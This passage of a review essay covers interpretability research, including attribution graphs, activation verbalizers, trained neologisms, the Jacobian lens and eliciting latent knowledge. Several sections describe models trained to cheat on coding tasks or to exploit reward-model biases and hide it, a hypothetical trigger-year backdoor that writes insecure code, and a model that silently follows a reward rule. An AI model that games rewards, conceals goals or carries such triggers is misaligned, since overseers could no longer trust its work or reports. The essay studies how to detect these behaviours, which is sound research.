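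Ameisen and colleagues compared the mechanisms by making the same change in the original model and the substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. They also describe a mechanism that the cross-layer design would hide. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer version condenses such a chain into its first step, so its simpler graph misrepresents how the original model works if that model contains the chain.

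The Dallas test partly avoids this problem because the original model produced "Sacramento". A substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that failed to appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the weakness "is therefore reduced and not removed", because the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder.

Some of the supporting evidence also comes from tests that are less strict than they look. The researchers apply each change over a range of layers and hold activations within that range fixed, which guarantees that the direct effects there match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass.

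Experiments that do not use a transcoder provide better support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the Dallas question through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From 257 influential neurons, the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those Lindsey and colleagues had found. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states. *MicroLens* (2026) obtained "Sacramento" from Gemma-3-4B by swapping directions from a tool that decodes words from activations. The two-step route therefore appears in several models and with different ways of finding features. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have also worked together to replicate and extend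 the work on attribution graphs.

### Finding algorithms

Attribution graphs can show how a model gets from one state to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their natural language autoencoders currently cannot reveal the geometry of representations, how they combine across layers, or what algorithms a model implements.

If a verbalizer correctly wrote that a model given 36 + 59 represents the answer 95, we still wouldn't know how the model got there. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along parallel paths, then combines them. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to what 9 + 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although we would expect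 92 because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The separate path for the last digit is well supported, but exactly how it responds to interference is less clear.

The graph contains features that detect pairs of digits, such as a 6 and a 9, before any features for the sum. Ameisen and colleagues show why some such step is necessary. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so we can write it as *p*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) + *v*(*y*). It follows that

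*p*(1, 4) + *p*(2, 3) = *p*(1, 3) + *p*(2, 4).

Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, and the feature is active whenever that input is positive. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two pairs have a positive total. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total because they contain the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive. The feature will therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This means the model cannot compute a general "sum is 5" feature in one step from the two numbers and needs intermediate features.

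Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, found low-dimensional activation subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Finding these subspaces requires comparing the activations for many numbers, whereas a verbalizer describes one activation at a time.

### The cost of explaining one prompt

Attribution graphs take a lot of work and often fail. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they present are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism.

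One common reason the method fails is that it takes the attention patterns as given. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Models often complete such text by looking back for an earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed it. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, but not how the model found that earlier word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it determined that B was correct.

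Gaps in the dictionary of features cause other failures. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a disguised request for malware, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. Sparse autoencoders have similar gaps. For example, a feature for US cities can fail to respond to New York and Los Angeles because more specific features respond to them instead. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite unpredictable gaps as a reason to describe activations in text, which is not restricted to a fixed dictionary.

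A person also has to label and group the features for each new prompt. Šekrst and Geld argue that this can't keep up with models that people use billions of times a day. Software now does some of the labelling and grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) started with 1,182 features in a graph for the Dallas prompt and automatically placed 458 of them in eight groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label the graphs for 100 two-step questions about capitals, and recovered the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. These questions are a favourable case, because researchers already know what the intermediate step should be.

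Automatic labels are also natural-language descriptions, so they need testing too. *ADAG* (2026) automatically described groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and steered each group on the Dallas question. After steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" was 53% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22%. After steering a group labelled "western state capitals", the probability of "Austin" was still 96.5%. Both labels sound relevant to the question, but only the first group had much influence on the answer.

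### Steering with edited descriptions

A description of a whole activation can face a similar test if researchers have a way to turn the text back into an activation. The reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder does this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to turn the couplet's rabbit into a mouse. If **Δ** is the reconstruction from the edited description minus the one from the original, they changed the target model's activation **h** at the line break to

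**h** + α ‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖.

The number α sets the length of the added vector relative to **h**, regardless of how far apart the two reconstructions are. If **Δ** is a fifth as long as **h** and α is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as **h** and two and a half times as long as the change the edit produced.

At a strength of 0.5 or more, no completions ended in "rabbit", but fewer than 80% ended in "mouse" or "house", because some of the text became partly incoherent. The researchers claim only that the description is causally connected to the output, roughly as a sparse autoencoder feature sometimes is.

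They also tried a more direct test, replacing the original activation entirely with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the same length. This did not change the rhyme on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest this may be because the plan matters most at a different layer, is spread over several tokens, or is partly missing from the reconstruction. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, direct replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The choice of layer could therefore plausibly explain the failure on Opus, though the models also differ in other ways.

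In the second experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt saying that even numbers earn a reward. A user then asked for a random odd number. Without the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number, but with it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's descriptions did mention it. The researchers edited them so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized", averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions, and added the average to a single token at the end of the reward rule. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

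However, the original behaviour was brittle. Whether Opus gave odd or even answers depended on small details of the prompt and the numerical calculations, and on the size of the promised reward. The experiment also appeared not to replicate on the public version of the model. Steering changed behaviour in this setup, but we can't infer from this how Opus usually treats rewards.

### A belief or the content of the edit

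Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that the description captured the model's "latent belief about the situation", which then guided its choice. They consider this result stronger evidence than the couplet, where steering may simply have promoted the word "mouse". The edited reward description did not tell the model to give an odd number.

Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker interpretation. The added vector may carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as if its prompt had said that even numbers incur a penalty. Similarly, putting up a "no parking" sign changes where people park, but tells us little about what they believed before. If so, the experiment shows that the altered state can influence the choice, but not whether that state was a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular output. The random vector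 doesn't rule out the weaker interpretation, because it controls for disruption but contains no alternative message about rewards.

Taken alone, the Dallas swap has the same weakness. Activating California could produce "Sacramento" even if Texas had played no part in the original answer. The suppression tests make it less likely that Texas played no part, because they changed the answer without supplying another state. A comparable test of the reward description would remove the information about reward without adding a penalty. For the couplet, researchers could add the mouse vector at other tokens. If it worked equally well everywhere, it would probably just be making the word more likely. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own features for planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that steering worked only at the line break.

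A more decisive experiment would take the replacement from the model's own activations. Researchers could run the model with two prompts that differ only in whether even or odd numbers earn the reward, and record the activations **h**₁ and **h**₂ at the end of each rule. If **d** is the direction of the edit, scaled to length 1, they would change the first activation to

**h**₁ + ((**h**₂ − **h**₁) · **d**) **d**.

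The swap changes the activation only along **d**, by as much as the model's own activation differs in that direction under the opposite rule. If **h**₁ has a component of −1 along **d** and **h**₂ has a component of 3, the swap adds 4. If the activation has length 40, steering at the strength of 0.5 used for the couplet would add 20.

If the description captured information that the model uses, the swap should increase the share of odd answers more than the same procedure does with random directions. If the edit itself supplied the content, the swap should have little effect, even though the larger vector works. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may also store the rule at other tokens.

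Even a successful swap would not show that the state was a belief. To test this, researchers could ask the model a different question, such as which of two answers labelled A and B would earn more. A belief about the reward should affect this answer too, whereas a tendency to write odd numbers should not. They could also put a warning before the rule that it is false. If the activation still encoded "even is rewarded" while the model's choices ignored the reward, the description would match the content of the prompt rather than what the model believed.

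## The view that existing human words are the wrong vocabulary

An intervention can show that a state affects a model's behaviour without showing that people have found the right word for it. Swapping the Texas features for California ones produces "Sacramento", but it might do so even if those features covered something slightly different from what people mean by Texas. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that such mismatches are normal because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. It argues that describing a machine's concepts in existing words therefore leads to misunderstanding, and proposes coining new words, or neologisms, for them.

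### Concepts that only partly overlap

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping regions, with some concepts shared and others held only by people or only by machines. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), one of her examples from the machine-only region is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern in the position that human players had not thought of. Nobody has yet identified such a pattern, so the example illustrates but does not prove the idea that machines have concepts people lack.

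Hewitt and colleagues also expect concepts that humans and machines seem to share to differ on closer inspection. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. The name encourages people to assume it responds to what they would call sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the two concepts probably differ in ways not yet found.

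Tests of neuron labels can't easily show how common such differences are. The low precision that Huang and colleagues measured could come partly from poor labelling and partly from neurons that represent concepts with no exact English name.

A useful new word would also need the right level of detail. No language has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, because nobody would need to use it again. The word "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues compare the overly specific word to a complete account of a network's circuits, and the overly general one to tests of its outputs alone. They doubt that a complete account would bring understanding, since biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand how it works.

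One objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Language models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code, which suggests that they now share more of our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed as machines approached human ability, but will widen again once machines surpass it, because they will do things that people don't know how to do. This reply is most convincing for systems such as AlphaGo. Language models learn mainly from human writing, so they are more likely to share the concepts of the people who wrote it.

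### Training a new word into a model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) test a way of giving a model a new word. Suppose they want a word *c* for answers that are one sentence long. They add an embedding for *c* to the model's vocabulary and start it at the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". They then take ordinary questions, add "Give me a *c* answer", and pair each one with a one-sentence response and with the model's usual long response. Training changes only the new embedding **e**, to minimise

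E[*L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)],

where *x* is the question containing the new word, *y*⁺ is the desired response and *y*⁻ is the usual one. The loss *L* falls as *y*⁺ becomes more probable, both in itself and relative to *y*⁻. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, everything it learns about the concept has to fit into one vector, which it processes like any other word.

They trained words for seven concepts into Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, using 700 questions for each. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

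(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences. Across the seven concepts, the average was 92%. The word for long answers closed the least, at 36%.

These results show that people can teach a model a word for a concept they already have, such as flattery or brevity. The argument for neologisms depends more on concepts that people lack. The closest example in the experiments is a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. We can define this concept in a sentence, but few people could recognise an example of it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the trained word, compared with 28% with five examples in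 the prompt. When the researchers asked for answers that were also short and full of numbers, the new words still did better on probability, but the share of answers with enough numbers fell from 87% to 47%.

### Asking a model what its new word means

After training, the researchers asked Gemma to explain its new words. It defined the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Nothing in the training had described the word, so Gemma had produced this definition from a vector learned from examples.

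A model could also make up a definition. To test for this, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had Gemini condense the replies into a definition. They then put the definition into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour, which they call plug-in evaluation. On average, the definitions closed 83% of the gap, close to the 92% for the words themselves. Single synonyms did much worse. The first synonym Gemma offered closed 25% of the gap, and the best closed 39%.

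A few sentences of ordinary English could therefore do most of what the trained vectors did, which is evidence that simple concepts, at least, don't need new words. It is weaker evidence that Gemma can explain itself, because its replies also demonstrated the behaviour. If every reply about the word for brevity is brief, Gemini can work out the meaning even if Gemma explains nothing. The researchers suspect that this sometimes happened with a word that made Gemma use "like" more often. The description of that word closed only 32% of the gap, although the word itself closed all of it.

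One synonym supports the opposite conclusion. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word it had been trained to associate with one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", without using the trained word, its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash had never encountered the trained word, but the same request cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that it affects models in a way people would not expect from its ordinary meaning.

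A natural language autoencoder might develop a private code that includes words like this. Plug-in evaluation would not reveal the problem, because it also uses a model to interpret the words.

Some of the other odd synonyms may partly describe the words where the embeddings started instead of what the embeddings learned. The embedding for short answers started at "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The one for incorrect answers started at "single", and its synonyms included "small" and "tiny". A request for an "exact" answer could also reasonably produce a shorter one. "Lack" is harder to dismiss, because its embedding started at a word chosen for having little meaning.

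### Chess concepts taught by example

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, so it had no direct reason to adopt human concepts. Researchers have nonetheless found some human concepts, such as king safety, in chess programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that went beyond human knowledge and tested whether strong players could learn them.

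Schut and colleagues presented the concepts through prototype positions, which are chess positions chosen to exemplify a concept, and asked four top grandmasters to solve them. Each grandmaster had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess. All four improved at solving the positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people do not yet have but can learn.

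The study is the best evidence here that people can learn concepts previously found only in machines, but it is less clear that learning them requires new words. It tested whether players could solve positions, which they might do without being able to say what the positions had in common. A name would help players discuss a concept, as "fork" and "pin" do, but it would not teach the concept to someone who hadn't seen the positions.

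Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They expect a new word to help only when the concept is just beyond what the learner already knows, and they suggest that Schut and colleagues chose champions for this reason. Schut and colleagues studied only four exceptional players, so their study can't show how many other people could learn the same concepts.

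### Defining new concepts in old words

One objection to the case for new words is that people can define new concepts with old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim do this with the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which they cite as a concept that English has no word for. They explain it as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company. This gives a reader new to the word a usable idea of it, though a Dutch speaker would probably find the explanation inadequate.

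They largely concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, if the description can be long. They still object that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not form words such as "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin abbreviations, but somebody still has to supply their meaning through definitions or examples. Sparse autoencoders already give researchers thousands of new names, such as "feature 2,317", which are useless until somebody explains them.

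An explanation can also be useful when it is only approximately right. AIhub reports an experiment by Kim and her colleagues in which people played a chef in a busy kitchen and received advice from a machine. Some advice gave only an instruction, such as to chop tomatoes, and some added a purpose, such as making the pasta sauce. Errors did less harm when the advice gave a purpose. When players used the advice only while learning the game, flawed advice with a purpose worked as well as perfect advice. However, the players already understood tomatoes and pasta sauce, so the experiment doesn't show that people can follow an approximate account of an unfamiliar concept.

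For a network, we can measure how much accuracy an approximate description loses. Suppose "positive sentiment" correctly predicts a neuron's activity on 80% of texts, and adding "except in sarcastic reviews" raises this to 90%. The corrected description is still short and uses only familiar words. If each further exception gained only a fraction of a percentage point, we would have reason to suspect that the neuron's concept is not close to any of ours. But Mu and Andreas's formula for vertical rails had a similar fault even though a two-word description was available.

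### Which representations a model can put into words

A description might fail because a word is missing, or because the model uses information that it never converts into a form it can talk about. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this information from what Anthropic's Claude models are ready to say.

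They first calculate how a small change in the activation **h**ₗ at layer *l* would affect the final-layer activation **z**, from which the model predicts its next word. They include effects at the same token and at later ones, and average over many positions in 1,000 short texts:

**J**ₗ = E[∂**z** / ∂**h**ₗ].

Averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output. Multiplying a new activation by **J**ₗ, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a matrix of derivatives. The lens gives each token its own direction at each layer.

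On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant". If these were 5 and 1, for example, they became 1 and 5, and the rest of the activation stayed the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

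Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at once. They use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that such a small set can express. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features aligned with it.

These percentages measure size and don't show importance. To test importance, the researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space part, typically 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They rescaled the two parts to equal size and used each to swap the item the model had chosen, such as a sport, for another. The J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Most of a concept's representation, by variance, therefore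 had little effect on what the model reported.

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, the neuroscientific theory that a small part of the brain's activity can be reported and used by many other processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

### Information used without words

The clearest example of information outside the J-space is line length. When Claude continues a passage whose lines all have a similar width, it breaks lines in about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The pattern held across eleven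 passages.

In other cases, a word appears in the lens but has no effect on the task. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Reading "Spanish" in the lens would therefore correctly describe the model's state but give a misleading explanation of how it chose its next words.

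They also suppressed the ten most active word directions at each token. Under the strongest suppression, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning, but not for more automatic processing.

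Human language can still describe at least some of the rest of the activation. "This line has 46 characters" is an ordinary English sentence. We can also easily describe features that Gurnee and colleagues found outside the J-space, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and another for section headings in academic papers. A method that relies on what the model is disposed to mention will miss such information, but a verbalizer trained on activations might learn to describe it.

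Natural language autoencoders recover most of the variance in activations, which suggests that their text conveys more than the J-space alone. However, the two measures of variance are not directly comparable, and a reconstructor can fill in details that the text omits but that usually accompany the ones it includes.

The 10% figure may also understate how much the model could express in words. The lens has one direction for each token, so it registers "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues could read "blackmail" directly when they built directions for whole words from the passages leading up to those words. The output is still a list of words, not a sentence.

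The researchers could not make sense of some lists, which may come from noise, from concepts that have no single-token name, or from content they failed to recognise. At normal strength, swapping countries gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping small numbers never did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may not match the direction for the corresponding word. The second possibility would be an example, in a familiar concept, of the mismatch that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect.

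### Behaviours that training has made automatic

The most worrying gap for someone investigating a model would be a harmful behaviour that works like the line break. Suppose a developer trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain year. If the response has become automatic, a probe might detect the trigger and an intervention might confirm its effect, even though the model could not report the trigger and the lens showed nothing relevant. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their method could miss a well-practised harmful behaviour.

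They tested two models with undesirable tendencies introduced by training, and the lens showed signs of both tendencies. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began responding to ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens. The other had learned to exploit biases in the system that scores responses during training, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens output even on unrelated questions.

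The coding model was an easy case, though, because its training began with documents that described the cheating in words. The words for deception appeared in the lens after this stage, before the model had practised cheating through reinforcement learning. A harder test would teach a model an unnamed trigger only through examples, then use a probe to confirm that the activations contain the trigger before checking whether any description mentions it. Gemma's ability to define words it had learned only from examples suggests that a model might sometimes pass. But Gemma had learned each concept as a word that the researchers could ask about, and an investigator looking for a hidden trigger has no such word.

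## Do descriptions come from the activation or from the reader's own knowledge?

A verbalizer is a capable language model, often a fine-tuned copy of the target, so its weights already store many facts before it receives any activation. Suppose the target processes the text "the United States", and a verbalizer prompted for the country's currency outputs "the dollar". The target may have retrieved the currency while processing the text, and the verbalizer may have decoded it from the activations. Or the activations may contain only the name of the country, and the verbalizer may have supplied the currency from its own training. The answer is correct either way, but if the verbalizer supplied the currency, we learn nothing about the target that we couldn't have learned from the input.

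Information about the target is privileged if it can't be had from the input text alone. The disagreement is over whether verbalizers convey any.

### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested Patchscopes, which needs no training, and the decoder that Pan and colleagues trained on LatentQA. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier work on verbalizers, such as questions about a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

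For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the copy averaged 64%, the same as the decoder, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the copy averaged 68%, the decoder 61% and Patchscopes 27%. The Llama decoder did significantly better than the copy on two of the six sets, both about athletes, and significantly worse on one, about the countries that foods come from.

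These scores show that the test is flawed, though the decoder may not be. A model without the activations does as well as the decoder, so the scores can't show whether the decoder read the target's own knowledge from the activations, even if it did so every time.

Millicent Li and colleagues then tested whether activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions. They trained separate models on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary Llama. With activations from every token, Llama averaged 64%, again level with the decoder. With the activation from only one token, it averaged up to 31%. Patchscopes averaged about 10% when limited to one attempt at the same layer. Its 38% score comes from trying every layer of the verbalizer and counting a correct answer from any of them. A verbalizer could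 therefore work by recovering the input, although the experiment doesn't show that it does.

Using a verbalizer from a different family reduces the overlap between its knowledge and the target's. However, a Ministral decoder trained on Llama's activations averaged only 8% accuracy. Ministral can answer most of these questions from the text, so it would have done much better if it had recovered even the names in them. It apparently could extract hardly any information from Llama's activations, so the result doesn't show where a successful verbalizer gets its answers.

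### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

A better test uses facts that only the target has learned. Millicent Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people, like those in the activation oracle test, and on interviews with them. In one version, each person's country, favourite sport and four other attributes matched what their name suggests. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In a third, they invented the attributes too, so that no other model could have learned them.

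When the attributes fitted the names, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% with shuffled attributes and to zero with invented ones, even though the target had learned the facts in every version. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the decoder's answers from its activations matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. For example, if the target had learned that Ahmed Hassan comes from Italy, the decoder would tend to read the name and give a country where it is common.

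The researchers also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer, but not the target, on facts about invented people. A verbalizer that reported only information from the target should have failed, but this one was right 27% of the time on average. In a similar test where both models had been trained on such facts, it averaged 24%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers could be lucky guesses, but the verbalizer evidently did not need the target to have been trained on the facts.

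Not all of the low scores are evidence against verbalizers, however. A linear probe trained directly on the target's activations also averaged only 25% in the test where both models had learned the facts. A target that can recall a fact when asked does not necessarily represent it in a readable form every time it processes the person's name. More varied training seems to help, since activation oracles sometimes named the right attribute even when the attributes were shuffled. The oracles could not have gotten those facts from the names or from their own knowledge, so they probably conveyed some privileged information, though not reliably.

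### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center described a more general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks normal. The model may represent the theft internally, because tracking what happens in the vault helps it predict the video. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads the model's internal state and answers whether the diamond is still there.

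They can train the reporter only on cases where a person knows the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator works out what the model knows and says it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and says that. Let *s* be the model's state, *v*(*s*) the video it predicts, *K*(*s*) what it knows about the diamond, and *H*(*v*(*s*)) what a person would conclude from the video. In every training case where the person is right,

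*K*(*s*) = *H*(*v*(*s*)),

so both reporters get the same loss. They differ when the video is misleading, but there the researchers have no correct labels, or have labels that favour the human simulator. The human simulator may even be easier to learn, since translating an unfamiliar model's knowledge could take more computation than imitating a person.

A verbalizer could answer from the input text rather than from what the target model represents. LatentQA's training answers describe the instructions given to the target, so a decoder would score perfectly if it recovered those instructions and answered as a careful reader would. Shuffling the facts about invented people makes the two methods give different answers, and researchers still know which answer is right. They usually have no such test for the questions they care about most, such as whether a model is deceiving them.

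An NLA is trained to reconstruct the activation, so its training doesn't rely on labels based on what a reader would conclude. But summarizing the input may be a good way to reconstruct the activation, so this training does not guarantee that the descriptions contain privileged information.

### Models that explain themselves

A verbalizer that shares the target's knowledge may give a correct description from that knowledge rather than from the activation, but similarity to the target can also help it read activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it, an advantage the paper calls privileged access.

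They first trained several models to describe sparse autoencoder features from Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction as a vector and described the kind of text that activates the feature. A direction does not come from any particular input, so the explainer can't succeed by recovering an input. The researchers also tested the explainers on whole activations, which they had not used in training. In the table, the score for features measures how well a description matches an existing label, out of 100. The score for whole activations is a simulation score like the one Bills and colleagues used for neurons, multiplied by 100.

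| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the target) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned first | 74 | 34 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |

The much larger Llama 70B did worse than the target's own copy, so general knowledge and ability did not determine the result. But Llama 3 8B did just as well as the copy, and the 70B model improved greatly when the researchers first learned a mapping between its activations and the target's. Belinda Li and colleagues suggest that similarity between the two models' activations predicts success. The advantage may therefore come mostly from using the same internal format, which a close relative shares, rather than from information a model has only about itself. This advantage also greatly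 reduced the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing features, compared with 35% for Qwen.

They then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the results of interventions on Qwen. In one task, Qwen reads "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the answer changes, and to what. It could guess from general knowledge that the new answer would be Italy, but not whether changing those particular layers and that token is enough to produce it. Qwen predicted the whole result correctly 64% of the time and Llama 54%.

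In another task, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and an explainer model predicted how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen was right 83% of the time as the explainer, and Llama was right 58% of the time. This larger gap is weaker evidence that Qwen can read its own internal states, because the explainer sees the question, so a copy of Qwen could answer it without the hint.

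### How much a reader can infer from one activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to trust a verbalizer more than a model's answer to a follow-up question. Suppose we want to know whether a model suspected, while writing a reply, that it was being tested. If we ask afterwards, the model can reread the whole conversation and combine clues that it hadn't combined at the time. A verbalizer that receives one activation has much less information, so they speculate that it is less able to draw new conclusions. They add that the answer to a follow-up question also depends on the model's honesty, whereas training rewards the verbalizer for conveying what the activation encodes.

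The text-recovery results partly support this argument, since Llama answered far fewer questions using text recovered from one activation than using text recovered from all of them. But restricting the input doesn't remove the verbalizer's own knowledge, so it can still guess a country from a single activation that encodes a name.

NLA descriptions contain details specific to the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* tested this with pairs of similar texts that call for different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A separate model answered a question about one text using only a description of either that text's activation or the other's. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the log-probability of the correct answer was on average 1.2 to 2.4 higher with the matching description,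 a factor of roughly 3 to 11 in probability. So the descriptions were more than guesses about a general topic. However, who lent the book is not privileged information, because anyone could read it in the text.

### Predicting behaviour on altered inputs

We can test whether descriptions add anything to the text without tracing where their information came from. Two predictors read the same conversation, and one also gets the descriptions. Both predict how the target would behave if somebody changed its input. The descriptions should improve the predictions if they faithfully explain what drove the behaviour, but not if they only repeat the text or add general knowledge that the predictor already has.

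*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test of this kind. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a target model on prompts drawn mostly from real chatbot conversations and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then makes about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and runs the target 30 times on each version to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

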